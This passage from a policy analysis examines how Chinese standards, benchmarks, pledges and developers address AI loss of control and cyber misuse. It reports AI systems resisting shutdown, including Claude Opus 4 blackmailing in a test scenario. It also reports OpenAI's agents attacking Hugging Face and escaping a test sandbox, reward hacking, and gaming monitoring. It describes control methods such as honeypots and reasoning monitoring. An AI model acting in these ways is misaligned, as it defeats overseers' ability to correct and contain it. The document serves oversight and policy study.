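TC260 did once raise loss of control in a document tied to filing. In chapter 4 of TC260-003, it told service providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to "exercise caution toward AI that may have the ability to deceive humans", copy itself or modify itself. In the same sentence, it told them to focus on AI that might write malware or help to create biological or chemical weapons. TC260 published the document in February 2024, about six months before version 1.0 of the Framework.

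Chapter 4 of TC260-003 used "shall", which marks a requirement in that document, rather than "should", which marks a recommendation. But under chapter 9, companies had to assess every provision in chapters 5 to 8 and none in chapter 4. A company could therefore file a complete report, with all three signatures, without mentioning deception or self-replication.

GB/T 45654-2025 does not mention deception, self-replication, self-modification, malware, or biological or chemical weapons. A question about making a pathogen might still fall under the promotion of terrorism, or under the catch-all risk of "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", but a model copying itself fits none of the listed risks.

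The standard's preface and introduction don't explain the change. One likely reason is that the 2025 standard pairs its requirements with an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance, and "exercise caution" is hard to evaluate that way. TC260 had also addressed loss of control by then in version 1.0 of the Framework and in its January 2025 plan for a separate standard on the subject, so it could reasonably have thought the sentence was redundant.

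Lobbying by developers is another possibility, but there is little evidence for it. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company are both listed as drafters of the 2025 standard. But Alibaba's cloud company and Zhipu also helped to draft TC260-003, and the warning stayed in. The Shanghai AI laboratory that studies frontier risks also took part in 2024, and a related Shanghai centre took part in 2025, so the drafters had access to people who knew the subject.

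In April 2025, TC260's testing standard for filing lost its only mention of loss-of-control dangers. In September, TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle of version 2.0 of the Framework, which is advisory. Of the two documents, only the standard affects whether a company may launch its service.

In the 2025 standard, TC260 also dropped a requirement that had given makers of open-weight models an indirect reason to file them. Under TC260-003, a Chinese company could build a public service on somebody else's foundation model only if the model's maker had filed it. Regulators may still ask about the underlying model during filing.

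### CAICT adds loss of control to its benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark with an industry alliance in April 2024, and it has become one of the main state-backed tests of Chinese models. CAICT says the original version covered data security, social ethics and content that crosses legal red lines, with more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods.

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its tests, with a new dimension for frontier safety. According to AI Safety in China, this dimension covers self-awareness in models, deception, loss of control, and misuse in dangerous domains. CAICT also added tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. The four frontier items are close to the Framework's concerns, although CAICT and TC260 answer to different regulators. A state-backed tester now officially treats loss of control as something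 to measure.

A benchmark's outline can include tests that nobody has run. AI Safety in China notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would evaluate the full range of frontier risks and publish the results. CAICT's published results in 2025 had also been narrower than its 2024 plan, covering only hallucination and the security of coding models.

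Companies register for the 2026 programme, CAICT tests their models in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter, highlighted several tests, including ones covering the safety of coding models, the trustworthiness of development platforms, AI smartphones, and how autonomously AI writes code. The coding-autonomy test is the closest of these to loss of control, since more autonomy leaves a person fewer chances to intervene. But it measures how much the AI can do alone, not whether it would stop when told.

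The first-quarter results covered on-device agents, which run on a user's own phone or computer. AI Safety in China reports that these agents rarely produced harmful content but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

In November, CAICT published a test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong (TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026)). The 26 models gave in 9.4% of the time on average. Fourteen exceeded 10%, and the worst reached 25.5%. The announcement does not name these models. It describes the test as checking whether a model keeps to the facts, its independent judgement and its principles. The results are useful for assessing chatbots, but the test is nearly the opposite of one for loss of control, because a sycophantic model follows its user too closely.

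### Fifteen coding models, mostly without names

CAICT's most detailed published tests concern cyberattacks, which the Framework treats as a related risk. In July 2025 CAICT evaluated 15 open-source coding models (two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family). It rated two high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", and published the full results that November.

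AI Safety in China summarises three kinds of test. In the first, non-experts who asked for code in ordinary language obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm unchanged. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. In the second, testers supplied code and asked for a malicious rewrite, which the models resisted 53.7% of the time. In the third, the models also made errors when explaining existing code, but CAICT thought this task less open to misuse.

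These poor results suggest that CAICT is willing to publish unflattering findings about Chinese models. In every case, though, a person asks for the malicious code and the model supplies it, so the tests would not show whether a model might attack a system on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

CAICT named the three companies but withheld the names behind most of the results, so outsiders generally cannot match a rating to a model. Only four of the 15 models scored better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high. Outsiders can't draw a similar conclusion about DeepSeek or Zhipu, because their models could account for all of the best ratings or both of the worst. ByteDance and Moonshot had no models in this group.

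CAICT sometimes names a model. According to ChinAI, the same November 2025 report names DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. About 6% of the model's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. But the report does not name a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attacks designed to induce such output.

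Anonymity has a practical justification, since CAICT depends on companies to register and fewer would do so if newspapers reported their bad scores by name. But it also means that a bad score puts little outside pressure on a company to improve. A hospital choosing between Qwen and GLM for its own software could learn from the report that coding models are risky in general, but would learn almost nothing about which to avoid.

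The November report also covers a flaw that makes R1 hard to stop. Researchers at Peking University found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" made the model reason endlessly, as did some strings of random characters. A time limit would solve this problem because the model was stuck and had no aim of its own, but a model that edits its own time limit would need a different test.

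### Why CAICT ranked loss of control medium-to-low

According to AI Safety in China, CAICT also recommends in the November 2025 report that governments and companies set priorities based on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers already visible in current systems (no examples given) | High | High | Not stated | High |
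| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-to-low |

The ranking followed from treating loss of control as a problem of artificial general intelligence, meaning future systems that could match people across most kinds of work. On that view, the danger would be severe but remote, so problems such as a data leak at a bank deserve attention sooner. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

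This is a defensible way to spend a limited budget, but the method gives too little weight to risks that need early preparation. Reliable shutdown tests take time to develop, so the work has to start before a dangerous model appears. Treating low technological maturity as a reason to wait makes this worse, because the best time to work out how to test a technology is before it matures.

CAICT's later evidence also weakens the ranking. Two months afterwards, in its January 2026 report, it described refusal to shut down as something frontier models were already doing. Besides the o3 experiment, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to try to prevent its shutdown in 84% of runs of a test scenario. These experiments used artificial settings, and all the models CAICT named in them were American. Even so, behaviour that testers can reproduce in current models no longer belongs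 in a category for distant possibilities. Under CAICT's own method, evidence of higher likelihood should move the risk up the list.

The January report also collects methods for what it calls autonomy testing, aimed at models that comply on the surface and break the rules underneath. They differ considerably from question banks:

- Testers can deliberately mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it can't save its good behaviour for the test.
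- They can set a honeypot, a trap disguised as a routine task, to see whether the model reveals an ability that it had hidden.
- They can monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer, and look for a mismatch.

CAICT attributes these methods mostly to Western organisations, including Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI, and presents them as examples that companies might learn from. This fits the observation in its November report that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values.

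The November report also does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China described the omission as surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously stressed the importance of the topic. The February benchmark partly fills this gap with its item on misuse in dangerous domains.

### The industry ministry's second benchmark

In July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another body under the industry ministry, began work on an AI safety benchmark and invited companies and experts to help build it. It argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard platform for compliance. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark's six dimensions will be content safety, value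 alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will combine human oversight with automated stress tests and fuzzing (feeding a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks). They will look for hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

The benchmark will cover 31 specific risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025 also lists 31 risks in five categories, and the Research Centre helped draft it. The two lists are probably related, and if they are the same, the new benchmark will mostly give companies a common way to test for the risks that filing already covers.

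Chen does not mention loss of control among the planned contents. These include "value alignment," which in a benchmark built around the 31 risks more likely refers to whether the model's answers agree with official values, though the Framework used the term in its 2025 principle on loss of control. The project was still recruiting in July, so its designers had time to add to the contents.

### Tests that companies choose to run

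Any other test for loss of control is voluntary. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests by Liu and colleagues cover deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, and Concordia AI and the UK's AI Security Institute also test Chinese models, but a developer may release a model without waiting for any of these tests. Companies may run similar tests privately, but they seldom publish safety results of any kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis found such results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)).

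The filing requirement does not cover some of the most important decisions. GB/T 45654-2025 defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public through an app or a programming interface. A company that uses a powerful agent only among its own staff falls outside this definition. Publishing weights also seems to fall outside it, though DeepSeek or Zhipu would still have to file a chatbot built on the same model.

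Regulators have a reasonable case for waiting before making these tests compulsory. CAICT considers current methods for identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate, and says results from different institutions are hard to compare. A bad compulsory test could reward models for hiding their behaviour and give regulators false confidence. The case for waiting is weaker for a simple check, such as repeatedly ordering a model to stop, because counting failures is no more subjective than having staff judge whether an answer harms the national image.

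Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law is a named drafter of both TC260-003 and its successor. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang said that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Instead, the rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

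## What the developers have pledged and published

No rule requires the five developers to test for loss of control, so the best evidence of their intentions is what they have voluntarily signed and published. Four of the five signed a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024, and Zhipu had already signed an international one. As far as outsiders can tell, none has published a framework committing it to hold back its own models at a stated level of danger.

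### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the international pledge on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory had to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The first sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

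A signatory's framework has to explain how the company assesses risks and when it would consider a severe risk "intolerable". If the company cannot keep a risk below that threshold, it promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted by the regulatory news service MLex (2025). This is the strongest promise in either pledge, but each company sets its own threshold, and nobody can penalise a company that ignores it.

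The Seoul text refers to severe risks in general, without mentioning loss of control, and lets each company decide which ones to cover. A signatory could therefore meet its commitment with a framework that dealt only with biological weapons and hacking.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, but the other four developers covered here did not. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and cautions that their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

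Zhipu missed the Paris deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found no published framework from the company in late 2025, or in evidence collected up to June 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). By November 2025 at least 12 companies worldwide had such frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Companies don't always keep to the frameworks they publish. FLI's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Outsiders could see these changes because the companies had published their promises. Zhipu's rules are private, so outsiders can't tell whether it has followed them.

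### The industry alliance's pledge

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed, as did ByteDance through its cloud company, Volcano Engine. Moonshot was not among these first signatories.

The pledge has six parts. Companies promise to:

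- set up safety teams, name a responsible leader and define "realistic" risk baselines
- have specialists attack each model before release or an update, to find its weaknesses
- protect training data and users' data
- secure the hardware and software that run their models
- disclose their safety measures and each model's limitations
- research the safety of frontier applications

The first part also calls for appropriate safety measures when a company open-sources a model. This matters more for the Chinese pledge than for the Seoul one because so many leading Chinese models have open weights. Singer thinks the Seoul pledge directly inspired the Chinese text because the two are so similar, sometimes using identical phrases.

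The most important difference is that the Chinese pledge has no equivalent of the promise not to develop or deploy a model. A company could choose to treat a "realistic" baseline as a threshold, but the pledge includes no provision for what should happen when a model falls short. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was not overregulating AI.

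Loss of control appears once, in the sixth part of the pledge. Signatories promise to assess risks in agents and embodied AI, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and to share their findings with the public. Because they promise only to research and report these risks, a company could find that its agent ignored stop orders, publish the result and release the agent without breaking the pledge.

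CAICT and its partners dropped even that phrase seven months later, in the revised pledge they presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The revision added a seventh part on international cooperation. According to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a Chinese technology site's report with the full text, it also added the prevention of frontier risks. But the new sixth part describes those risks as the misuse of AI in frontier fields and high-risk settings. That description doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its own shutdown script, because no one is misusing it.

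The revision went in the opposite direction from TC260, which added "preventing loss of control" to the Framework's principles less than two months later. The pledge's drafters may have thought the broad term "frontier risks" was enough, but a company that follows the newer version makes no specific promise to study whether its agents stay under control. IT之家's report does not list signatories to the revision, so it is unclear whether the four developers endorsed the change.

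Concordia AI considered the 2024 pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying it out, including how their safety teams were structured and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed what they had done. This follow-up gives the pledge some substance, but companies' descriptions of their own procedures are much weaker evidence than test results.

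Singer thought the pledge might foreshadow regulation. An earlier pledge from the same alliance, based on work in 2019 and 2020, had formed a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Nearly two years after the 2024 pledge, no comparable rule on loss of control exists, though the mandatory agent standard now being drafted could become one.

### The Shanghai framework and its red lines

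The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the nonprofit Concordia AI wrote the most detailed Chinese framework for frontier risks, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026.

Version 2.0 has six stages for developers: identify the risks, set thresholds, analyse the model, evaluate the results, reduce the risks, and govern the whole process. The thresholds are either red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, or yellow lines, which are early warnings that the developer should strengthen its safeguards. The red lines cover cyberattack, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

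The evaluation stage puts a model in one of three zones, and the zone determines what the developer may do with it. The right-hand column below comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for open-weight models.

| Zone | General treatment | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights in full, with documentation |
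| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and specific authorisation | Release in stages, or only to vetted users, or sell access while testing continues |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release until a new evaluation |

Suppose a coding agent crosses a yellow line because tests show that it can widen its own permissions. A company that sells access to the agent through its own servers can check customers' identities, filter requests and monitor use. Version 2.0 relies on such controls in the yellow zone. A company that publishes the weights can no longer use these controls after release, so Tse and colleagues place the decision earlier, when the company chooses how to release the model.

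This framework settles several points that TC260 leaves open. It makes the developer responsible for acting, requires a judgement about the model before release, and attaches a consequence to a bad result. Its provisions on loss of control are therefore much closer to instructions than anything in TC260's text. But the framework is voluntary, and companies don't have to send their results to anyone.

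There is little sign that the five developers have adopted it, and the laboratory itself ran the tests that Liu and colleagues report. It could still influence companies indirectly if TC260's working group on AI safety, which the laboratory's director chairs, drew on it when drafting standards.

### Zhipu's open-weight framework

Zhipu has come closest to adopting the Shanghai framework. Under its international name, Z.ai, it published the companion document with Concordia AI in November 2026. Three of the eight listed contributors work for Zhipu.

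Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for calling a capability dangerous should be lower for open models than for closed ones. They say developers should therefore test what a well-funded attacker could make a model do after removing its safeguards, rather than how it behaves at release. They recommend simulating such attacks before release, giving auditors full access to the weights, and testing again after any material change to the training, tools or form of release.

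They give no numerical thresholds. A developer weighs where people will use the model, who might abuse it and what it can do, then compares the total with society's ability to absorb the harm. Two careful assessors could easily disagree, as they could under TC260's grading scheme, but here they would disagree before the weights are public.

The depth of testing also depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. One that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. Lighter checks make sense for a single release, since a weak model adds little to what criminals can already get. Over several years, however, a company that always trails the leaders could keep justifying light checks while its models became far more dangerous in absolute terms. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and ask developers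 to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

They leave loss of control out of their list of risks. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes that risk worse than selling access does, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is right for some cases, since an agent that escapes during a company's internal test does the same damage whether or not the company later publishes the weights.

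Other parts of the same document weaken the argument. Tse and colleagues warn that an open model's flaws, including an ability to game monitoring after deployment, spread to everything built on it, and that corrections reach only users who choose to install them. An open agent that sabotaged its shutdown script would therefore keep doing so in every copy that wasn't updated. Evidence of such failures would also be hard to collect, because the developer cannot see what happens to the copies.

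The document also adopts version 2.0's red lines, including the one on loss of control. It recommends that model documentation disclose whether safety monitoring covers a model's full reasoning or only its final answer, since a model might form a harmful plan while its answers look compliant. Outsiders could check the five developers' published documentation for this disclosure.

The companion document does not fulfil Zhipu's Seoul promise. It makes recommendations to open-weight developers in general, but it does not say who at Zhipu decides on a release, nor does it commit the company to stop at a red line. It cites Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August as an example of good practice, but that decision does not bind the company in future releases.

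The document does matter for uptake, because Zhipu cites TC260's Framework in it. Zhipu does so in support of clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibiting certain uses and assigning security duties in the open-source community, not in connection with the Framework's provisions on loss of control. The citation shows that the Framework figures in Zhipu's thinking about openness, but it is no evidence that the Framework shaped the company's approach to agents that disobey.

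### How the safety index graded three of the five

Concordia AI reportedly found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. One report was enough for a company to be counted, and SemiAnalysis's much lower figure for individual releases suggests that even companies that publish results do so rarely.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which considers more than test results, covers nine companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' rankings in April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier systems, and it left out Moonshot and ByteDance.

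FLI's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company a survey. Zhipu answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against absolute standards, with no fixed weights for the indicators. FLI averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score on a scale where 4.3 is an A+ and 0 is an F.

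| Area | Anthropic (top score) | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |

Two of these areas bear directly on loss of control. Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication, and existential safety includes monitoring for misaligned models inside the company. All three Chinese developers failed both. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral also received an F in existential safety, where no developer scored above D+.

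Since the previous edition, Zhipu and DeepSeek have each fallen from a D, while Alibaba has stayed at D-. The 0.01 gap between Zhipu and Alibaba is too small to mean anything.

The D- grades for safety frameworks are generous, because neither company had published one. Reviewers gave some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing pledges, which one reviewer called "generic". For all three developers, the index attributes the rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership on safety. It describes leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards highly advanced AI.

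Zhipu's answers to the previous survey suggest that it does more than it publishes. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on safety and a written policy to notify the regulator promptly if testing showed that a model exceeded its threshold for "unacceptable risk". Outsiders don't know what that threshold is or whether it covers loss of control. A policy of telling only the regulator fits the system that Zhang Linghan described.

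### Objections to the index

Mistral, which came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises open models, whose users decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. The complaint has some merit. One indicator is whether a company stops people from removing safeguards through further training, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public. Another covers watermarks, which users of an open model can strip out.

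Openness explains only part of the result. Most of the indicators on governance and safety frameworks don't depend on how a company releases its models. DeepSeek could publish a whistleblowing policy or a release threshold and still keep its models open. xAI, which runs its Grok models as its own service, scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba.

A stronger objection is that the method favors the kind of disclosure that American companies make in English. Chinese developers send safety assessments to regulators, who don't publish them, and may describe their work in Chinese reports that foreign researchers miss. The index also tracks whether companies signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, but it has no separate indicator for the Chinese industry pledge.

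FLI has tried to correct for this. It gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation in each area, and the panel included Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. It also offered every company the survey to fill gaps in the public record. Zhipu answered it and Alibaba did not, yet they scored almost the same, which suggests that missing English-language documentation accounts for only part of the low grades.

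Axios also notes that FLI has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Their views may well have made the grades harsher, but the reviewers brought the same views to American companies, and a less worried panel would still have found no published framework from any of the three Chinese developers. FLI concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so the index is best read as a measure of what companies let outsiders check.

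### The five developers compared

The table combines the pledges and the published record. For Moonshot and ByteDance, which FLI did not grade, the evidence on frameworks is thinner.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | 2024 Chinese industry pledge | Published safety framework | Published frontier-risk results, as of FLI's June 2026 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | None found | Little or nothing to assess |
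| Alibaba | No | Yes | None found | Little or nothing to assess, though reviewers praised its disclosure of misaligned behaviour |
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | General guidance for open-weight models, with Concordia AI; no binding framework of its own | Little or nothing to assess |
| Moonshot | No | Not among the first 17 | None known | Not graded |
| ByteDance | No | Yes, through Volcano Engine | None known | Not graded |

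## Zhipu and Moonshot: delayed release and limits on cyber use

Zhipu and Moonshot each changed how they released a model in the second half of 2026 and gave hacking as the reason. In August, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. In October, Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. No rule required either step, and they are the clearest public safety decisions by any of the five developers. Both steps mainly address misuse by people, and make it harder for a model to escape human control only as a side effect. Neither company is known to have cited the Framework as its reason.

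### Why Zhipu held back GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, which had come out in June according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). All the improvement therefore came from post-training, in which a developer gives an existing model practice tasks and rewards it for success. Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training.

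The table gives Zhipu's own test results. The last column is for Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that lacks its cybersecurity safeguards and that only vetted organisations can use.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and confirm flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
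| ExploitGym | Develop attacks within six hours (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 became slightly better at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them. The gain in exploitation is more worrying because an attacker needs a working attack, while a defender can often repair a flaw without building one. But Baptista and Chen, in their Reuters coverage of the launch, point out that defensive researchers also routinely build attacks to prove that a flaw is real.

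The ability that Zhipu calls "emergent" was only partly an accident. The company had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) explains that the model's skill at building attacks then grew beyond what Zhipu had aimed for. So the company expected some increase but misjudged its size. Capability thresholds are meant for this situation. Under METR's template, for example, a developer would have run lighter tests during training and known in advance which score called for extra precautions. Zhipu appears to have decided on its precautions after it saw the scores.

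### What happened in the two weeks

Zhipu restricted access to GLM-5.3 from the day it announced the model. Its launch post said that selected security partners would "first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings" (quoted in Knight, 2026, *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*). The company planned to widen access later and release the weights once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened its safeguards.

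It is not clear exactly who the early partners were. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An Xin, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and DARKNAVY, as participants in trials that Zhipu had already run. Those trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. The participants are obvious candidates for early access, but the article doesn't identify them as early partners. The group was not purely Chinese, since the head of Vercel, an American web-hosting company, said within four days of the launch that his engineers had tried using GLM-5.3 to find bugs. Others could apply through a sign-up form, which someone has reproduced on Hugging Face under the title *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*. It invites organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and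 technology.

The hold was also narrower than "limited release" suggests, and its strictest limit was on the weights. Knight described the model on 18 August as available only to trusted partners, but DeepLearning.AI, writing while the weights were still unreleased, listed it as available to Zhipu's coding subscribers and paying API customers. Zhipu may have opened access in between, or it may have sold access for ordinary coding from the start and reserved the riskiest functions for partners. The second explanation would match Reuters' report that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions.

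That limit did not cover a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights Zhipu released in the same period under a permissive licence. Flash had already been available anonymously as "Ox Alpha" on platforms where programmers try out models. Zhipu may have judged it too weak to need a hold, but DeepLearning.AI reports no cyber scores for it.

Zhipu's two-week delay is not long by industry standards. Moonshot had put Kimi K3 on its own services on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. Moonshot explained in *Kimi K3* (2026) that it needed time to settle technical details with the companies and volunteers whose software would run the model. Zhipu's delay was about three days longer, but the more important difference is that Zhipu cited safety. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified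 a delayed release of weights on those grounds before.

When Zhipu began the hold, it also announced roughly when it would end. A developer cannot know the release date in advance if the release depends on test results. Zhipu might have extended the hold if its partners had found something alarming, but it has not published a level of cyber ability that would have led it to do so. The delay therefore seems to have served more to give defenders time to prepare than to decide whether to release the model.

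The two-week head start had some value because partners could scan their own systems with GLM-5.3 before criminals could download it. But two weeks is short for anyone who learned of a serious flaw on 14 August, since security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Makers of software included in the earlier trials may have had longer.

### Safeguards that stay behind

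In Reuters' report, Zhipu listed several layers of protection but gave little detail about how it had hardened the model. It had built systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The aim was to separate attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised testing.

The screening and monitoring work only where Zhipu hosts the model. The training to refuse is part of the released weights, but it is not secure once others run them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

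Axios reports that Zhipu acknowledged in its post on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. TC260 acknowledged almost the same limit for open models in version 3.0 of the Framework, published a month later. The "trusted access" programme for sensitive functions has the same weakness, because the released weights contain the capabilities behind those functions. DeepLearning.AI calls Zhipu's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

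Zhipu justified accepting this by arguing that advanced defensive tools should reach small security teams and volunteer open-source maintainers, and not belong to a few closed providers. The Hugging Face break-in in July supports this argument, because it showed that safeguards do harm when they cannot distinguish investigators from attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

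OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disagreed three days after the launch. He linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, and its own agents had caused the most serious incident of the summer. But Brockman is right about open weights, and Zhipu's admission about control supports his point.

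### What Zhipu has published about safety

The weights are now on Hugging Face, where the model card showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. It also listed three models that others had fine-tuned from GLM-5.3 and 37 compressed versions, none of which Zhipu can recall.

The card contains detailed benchmark scores but doesn't describe what the partners tried during the two weeks of safety work, what they found or what Zhipu changed as a result. The technical report it refers readers to is about GLM-5, an earlier model.

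The material most relevant to loss of control is in the footnotes, where Zhipu explains how it kept the model from cheating. In the three hacking tests, Zhipu let the agent reach only a short list of approved websites. In CyberGym, it also deleted the project's version history, which could have revealed the answers. For a test in which a model trains another model, Zhipu had an AI agent check the solutions for forbidden calls to outside services. DeepLearning.AI adds that the company studied reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward through a loophole without doing the task, and tried to prevent it during training.

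A developer takes such precautions because it expects its models to break rules for a better score. TC260 describes this behaviour in entry 2.1.1(d) of version 3.0, and OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the tests, ExploitGym, in July. But Zhipu presents the precautions as a way to keep its scores fair, and does not report how often GLM-5.3 tried to cheat, or how. Zhipu could easily have published that count, which would have been more informative about loss of control than any score in the card.

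Zhipu's list of approved websites includes two that supply software packages, so that the agent can install basic tools. OpenAI's agents had escaped through a package-supply system. Zhipu's arrangement may well be safer than OpenAI's was, but approving only familiar sites doesn't prevent an agent from escaping the same way.

Zhipu does not cite the Framework, TC260, the CAC or any other regulator in the card. The parts of the launch announcement that Reuters, Axios and WIRED quote do not mention a regulator either. Zhipu did cite the Framework in November, in its guidance for open-weight developers with Concordia AI, where it presented the GLM-5.3 release as good practice. If the Framework had been behind the August decision, that guidance would have been a natural place to say so.

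Zhipu had other reasons for caution in August. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post on 8 July, reported that policy analysts thought Chinese regulation might soon change, as models like GLM-5.2 closed the gap with the best closed ones. A developer whose business depends on open weights would want to show that it could manage them responsibly before officials decided how they should be managed.

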